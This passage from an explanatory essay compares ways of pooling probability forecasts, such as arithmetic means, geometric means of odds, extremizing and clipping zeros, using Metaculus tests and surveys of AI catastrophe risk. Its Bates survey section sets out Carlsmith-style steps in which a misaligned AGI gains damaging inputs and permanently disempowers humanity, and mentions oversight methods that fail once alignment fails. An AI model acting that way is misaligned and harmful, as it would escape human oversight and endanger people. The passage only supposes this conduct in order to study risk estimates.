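| Geometric mean of odds, Neyman's factor, starting from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric mean of odds, Neyman's factor, starting from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Extremizing both rules cuts the gap in log score by more than three-quarters, from 0.022 to 0.005, so Mennen seems to have been mostly right about Metaculus. Sevilla chose the best factors using the same questions he scored, so both extremized scores overstate how well the rules would do on future questions. But each rule had one factor to fit, so the comparison is still reasonably fair.

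Simon M found a similar pattern when a reader of *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* suggested fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve over probabilities from 0 to 1) to each question's forecasts. He thought the median of this curve worked as an extremized arithmetic mean. The median scored better than the arithmetic mean, but its advantage seemed to shrink on more recent questions, as the Metaculus crowd became better calibrated.

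The average of well-calibrated forecasts can still be underconfident if the forecasters have different information, as in the earlier example of two experts who each see one coin toss. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, point out that this applies to averages of log odds as well as averages of probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds may also benefit from extremizing.

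### How much to extremize

Simon M first tried extremizing by a factor of 2.5. With recency weights, this improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. At Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, which scored better than not extremizing.

Simon M wasn't persuaded, because unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, you can always find an extremizing factor that would have improved its past forecasts. By Metaculus's own measure, the crowd had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so a factor that worked on the older questions might be too large for new ones. He also thought there was less reason to extremize when forecasters can see each other's forecasts, as they can on Metaculus.

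Sevilla replied that a crowd's confidence probably changes gradually, so the factor that worked best on the last 100 questions should still help on the next 100. He put the chance of this at about 70%. Simon M simulated this policy on past questions and found that over the most recent 200 or so it scored only marginally better than the plain geometric mean of odds and the median. He offered to bet against Sevilla at 70%.

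Neyman's factor partly answers the objection about hindsight, because it depends only on the number of forecasters. For 78 forecasters it is about 1.72. With a starting point of 50%, it scored almost as well as the factor Sevilla had fitted to the data, which is probably the best evidence for extremizing in the Metaculus tests. The even better result in the last row of the table is less convincing, because Sevilla used a starting point of 36%. That was the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known in advance. He checked that this share had been fairly stable over time, but it could differ for a new set of questions.

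Good Judgment Project data suggest that the right amount of extremizing depends on whether the forecasters worked together. Satopää and colleagues' 2022 comparison included a Bayesian method that usually extremizes the probit average, by an amount that depends on the number of forecasters and how much they disagree. It was the most accurate of the statistical methods that need no past performance data. But people who have already shared their information have less left to combine, and the method did worse than the plain probit average when nearly all the forecasters came from the same team.

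For language models, the best adjustment can be to move the pooled forecast towards 50% instead of extremizing it. In Peng and colleagues' larger groups, the learned log-odds weights of the best pairs sum to between 0.65 and 0.85, which has this effect. They also tried a version of Chen and colleagues' rule that extremizes by a factor of 1.12. It matched or beat both members in 41% of the 97 pairs, against 52% for the plain geometric mean of odds. A factor that worked for people on Metaculus in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another group.

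### Forecasts below 1%

The two rules differ most when some forecasts are very small, but the tests provide little evidence about such cases. Simon M's script, which Sevilla reused, places every forecast on a grid from 1% to 99%. Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 with 1% and 99% in their 2022 study, and Murphy's system could not submit anything below 2%. Peng and colleagues set no such floor, but if one model's forecast was 0% and the other's wasn't 100%, they set the pooled forecast to 0% under every rule, including the arithmetic mean. Their test therefore can't show whether a single zero should override another forecast.

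A floor of 1% hides most of the disagreement in the insider example. Raising the insider's 0.1% to 1% makes the arithmetic mean 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds 3.2%, a ratio of 1.7 instead of about 5. A rule could do well on forecasts of 1% or more and still give poor answers when someone says 0.1% or 0.01%.

Checking this directly would take many more questions about unlikely events. Suppose one rule gives 1% for each of a set of independent events and the other gives 0.1%. If 1% is right, there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 such events will happen. So 300 questions that all resolved "no" would only just count against the higher figure at the usual 5% significance level. The tests above were possible because they had enough questions to average over, and those questions resolved within a few years at most, often within months.

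## How the choice of average changes estimates of AI risk

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the choice of average changes the pooled estimate much more than it did for the four nuclear estimates. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The table shows the pooled estimate under each rule, before and after the most optimistic person changes their forecast from 0.1% to 0.001%. The extremized versions use Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five forecasters, which is 1.53.

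| Pooling rule | Lowest answer 0.1% | Lowest answer 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Extremized from 50% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Extremized from a 5% base rate | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Extremized from a 1% base rate | 15.0% | 4.1% |

The arithmetic mean is high mainly because one person answered 90%, which contributes 18 of the 23.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to confident answers near either 0% or 100%. If that person had answered 99% instead, the geometric mean would rise from 6.1% to 9.6%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 23.2% to 25.0%.

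Extremizing makes the result depend heavily on the starting point, because it pushes the pooled forecast further away from that point. The same five answers give 1.5% if you start from 50%, which is above the pooled forecast, and 15% if you start from 1%, which is below it. There is no established base rate for AI catastrophe, so the choice of starting point is largely a matter of judgement.

### Bates's survey

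The best-known real example is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), an essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to test its views on AI. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI at 15%, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the essay arrived at 1.6%. The fund had said that a figure as low as 3% would change its plans substantially.

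Bates has a background in health economics and posted the essay under the name Froolow. The essay reports a survey of 42 readers of online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened. Bates pooled the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds.

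| Step | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| AGI with the intended goals is much harder to build at first than an attractive but misaligned version | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
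| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six (product) | 18.7% |

Bates thought 18.7% was misleading because it doesn't reflect how much people disagree about each step. A single low answer sharply lowers the product, and no other answer can raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged.

To account for the disagreement, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate whether there are other civilisations in the universe. Bates generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each one multiplied together six answers, one for each step, with each answer taken from a randomly chosen respondent. About half the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

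Readers wanted to know how much of the drop came from mixing different people's answers, so Bates also multiplied each respondent's six answers together and pooled the results.

| Forecasts pooled | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic forecasts with mixed answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The choice of average affects the estimate more than mixing the answers does. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by 6 in the first row and by 7.5 in the second, while mixing reduces it by less than half in either column. Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows don't use exactly the same data. With the arithmetic mean, the estimate from the mixed forecasts would have stayed well above the fund's 3% threshold.

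A few very low answers had a large effect on the 1.6%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds for the mixed forecasts rose to about 7%.

### Correlated answers

Mixing the answers assumes that a person who is optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. One reader questioned this assumption with two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, which multiplies to one in a million, and Bjorn gives each 99%, which multiplies to 94%. The arithmetic mean of their totals is 47% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. Mixing their answers first lowers these to 2.6% and 0.1%, because most of the mixed forecasts contain several of Aida's low answers. But Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about something general, such as how hard it is to control a machine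 smarter than its makers, so if Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, you would trust him less on the other five.

Bates accepted that this was the strongest objection to the method, but found only modest correlations between most of the steps. The gap between 1.6% and 2.3% also seemed tolerable in an estimate meant to be right only to within a factor of ten.

Sevilla also objected to the mixing, in a comment on 1 October 2023 on Jason Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), which announced a third prize for Bates's essay. He thought the geometric mean of odds was a fine choice and that the "core problem" was assuming that the steps were independent. In his view, Bates should have taken each forecaster's total probability of doom and pooled those totals by the geometric mean of odds. He added that he didn't consider a survey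 of random people particularly strong evidence.

Sevilla's proposal gives 2.3% if each person's total is calculated by multiplying their six answers. But Bates also asked respondents directly for their overall probability of catastrophe, and the geometric mean of odds of those answers was 23.2% (39.1% among self-described experts). The direct answers seem closer to the considered overall judgements that Sevilla's rule is meant for. If so, his correction would raise Bates's headline figure from 1.6% to 23.2% without changing the type of average.

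It isn't clear why the two figures are so far apart. People may overestimate the overall probability because they don't realize how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied. They may also set the probabilities of the individual steps too low, because it is hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have already happened.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives an example of the second mistake. It discusses a model in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards all fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But some methods of overseeing AI rely on aligned AI, so they can't work once alignment has failed. If those methods account for half of the chance that oversight succeeds, the chance that oversight fails rises from 50% to 75%, and the total rises to 9.4%. Also allowing for methods that depend on a ban on AI research raises the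 total to 10.4%. A respondent who overlooked such connections would give too low a total, and neither average would correct it.

The geometric mean of odds doesn't always give the lower estimate. If you pool the forecasts for each step separately and then multiply the results, it gives the 18.7% that Bates started with, while the arithmetic mean gives 9.7%. Most steps have pooled answers well above 50%, and for those steps the geometric mean of odds gives more weight to people who are nearly certain the step will happen.

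### What surveys of AI risk report

Most surveys on AI catastrophe emphasize the median. AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, got answers from 2,778 of them in 2023. Its methods *FAQ* puts the median probability of human extinction or something similar at 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. On the version about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the 5% median. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

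A February 2026 survey covered a much more worried group: 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The question wasn't limited to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also gives medians as its main results. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the results on AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

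| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The two medians for extinction by 2100 can be pooled as if they were two forecasts. Their arithmetic mean is 1.7% and their geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, so the choice of average matters less than the choice of group. For extinction by 2030, the groups are much further apart in relative terms, and the arithmetic mean (0.01%) is about seven times the geometric mean of odds (0.0014%).

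The tournament's early results don't settle which group forecasts better. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The median forecast on those questions was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation.

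The institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, a much less extreme event. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because an event could exceed this threshold a thousandfold without threatening humanity's survival.

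None of these summaries gives a geometric mean of odds, and you can't calculate one from a median and a mean. In the five-person panel, changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.001% left the median the same and barely changed the mean, but cut the geometric mean of odds by more than half. You would need the individual answers, including the exact values of the smallest ones.

### Answers of 0%

Some survey respondents give AI catastrophe a 0% probability, and a single such answer makes the geometric mean of odds zero. If another respondent gives 100%, the mean is undefined. Analysts therefore usually replace 0% with a small probability, a step known as clipping, and the result depends on the value they choose.

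Suppose nine people say 5% and one says 0%. The arithmetic mean is 4.5%. The geometric mean of odds is 4.3% if you replace the zero with 1%, and 2.7% if you replace it with 0.01%. Whenever a tenth of respondents say 0%, replacing those zeros with 0.01% instead of 1% divides the pooled odds by about 1.6. Each further hundredfold reduction in the replacement value does the same, and you can't determine the right value from the respondents' answers.

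Bates changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% for each step, reasoning that people who give such answers mean "almost certain". Other answers stayed as they were, so someone who answered 0.1% counted as more confident than someone who answered 0%. Bates admitted that this was inelegant. The Metaculus tests applied a 1% floor to the final forecasts, whereas Bates raised only the 0% answers for single steps, so the product of a person's answers could still be far below 1%.

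Ted Sanders, another commenter on Schukraft's announcement, thought it plainly wrong that a single 0% could reduce the whole estimate to zero. Sevilla replied that you can safely ignore anyone who says 0%, because they aren't taking the question seriously. In the example above, doing so would give 5%. He also suggested replacing forecasts outside the 5th and 95th percentiles with the values at those percentiles. Replacing them works for one or two zeros in a large survey, but if a tenth of the respondents say 0%, the 5th percentile is also 0%. Ignoring a tenth of the respondents is also harder to defend than ignoring one eccentric, particularly if they are the most sceptical.

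### The probability to act on

Ord's main objection to the geometric mean of odds was that it leads to bad decisions. Suppose you can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%, as in the insider example. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, favors the gamble because it makes the gamble worth about 25. The geometric mean of odds, 1.04%, makes it worth only about 5, which favors the sure 10.

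Ord then lowered the second expert's forecast to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls so far that the gamble would be worth less than 10 even if the prize were 500,000. This seemed crazy to Ord, since one of the two experts still thinks you have a 10% chance of winning.

One reader replied that two well-calibrated experts would rarely disagree by that much unless one of them knew something decisive, in which case the tiny probability deserves a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientific experts often give such numbers because they run a model, get one in a trillion and report it as the probability, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. A very low estimate of AI risk could likewise come from a strong argument or from a model that leaves out the dangerous cases.

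Sevilla pointed out in 2023 that the arithmetic mean has the opposite problem, because one dissenter can keep it high. If one of ten experts says 90%, the pooled probability can't be lower than 9%, whatever the other nine think. That is too high if the other nine have good reasons to dismiss the dissenter, but reasonable if you think each of the ten is equally likely to be right.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation behind the Future Fund, made a similar objection to Bates's essay with a bet on two coins. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you consider both equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the right probability to bet on is the average, 25%. At that probability the bet is worth $5 on average, so you should accept it. The geometric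 mean of odds gives 9.0%, at which you would expect to lose about $11. (Rheingans-Yoo gave the figure as 9.85%, but those are the odds rather than the probability.)

The mixture view clearly applies to the coin bet, because one of the two chances is correct and you don't know which. Bates agreed that the arithmetic mean was better for this bet, but still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds for the survey, where the numbers were people's forecasts. However, the essay also describes the synthetic forecasts as different worlds we might live in. Another reader noticed that this description makes the 1.6% impossible, because the simulation gave a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%, and those worlds alone add more than 2.6 percentage points to the overall risk.

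The method makes more sense for its original subject, the number of other civilisations in the universe. If there is a 50% chance that there are ten billion and a 50% chance that there are none, the average is five billion, but you shouldn't be surprised to see none. The average doesn't show how likely it is that there are any. In the AI case, the quantity is already a probability, so if the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 18%.

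Rheingans-Yoo suggested pooling other people's estimates by the geometric mean of odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over your own remaining uncertainty before you bet. This handles the coin bet correctly, since the 1% and 49% describe your own uncertainty and not two people's opinions. But it leaves open how much of the experts' disagreement should become your own uncertainty. Suppose three experts give odds of 1:1,000, 1:100 and 1:10. The geometric mean of odds is about 1%. If you then consider each expert equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is 3.4%, the same as if you had skipped the first step.

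Sevilla argued that the right average does not depend on what you will use it for, because an ideal reasoner would treat the experts' forecasts as evidence, arrive at one probability for the event, and use it for every decision. On this view, a reason to treat the risk as higher when you make a bet is also a reason to believe that it is higher. The spread of the forecasts still matters, mainly because it shows how much you could learn from further evidence.

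An example from Ord seems to count against this. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the institution's expected lifespan is 505 years. But a constant yearly risk of 5.05%, the arithmetic mean, implies only about 20 years, and 1.04%, the geometric mean of odds, implies about 96. An expected lifespan of 505 years requires a constant yearly risk of 0.198%, which is lower than both means.

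The conflict disappears once you account for what you learn each year. The chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%, but each year the institution survives makes the second expert more likely to be right, so the yearly risk falls over time. You can therefore use the same probabilities for a one-year bet and a 500-year plan, as Sevilla wanted, but in this example the first-year probability is the arithmetic mean of the experts' forecasts.
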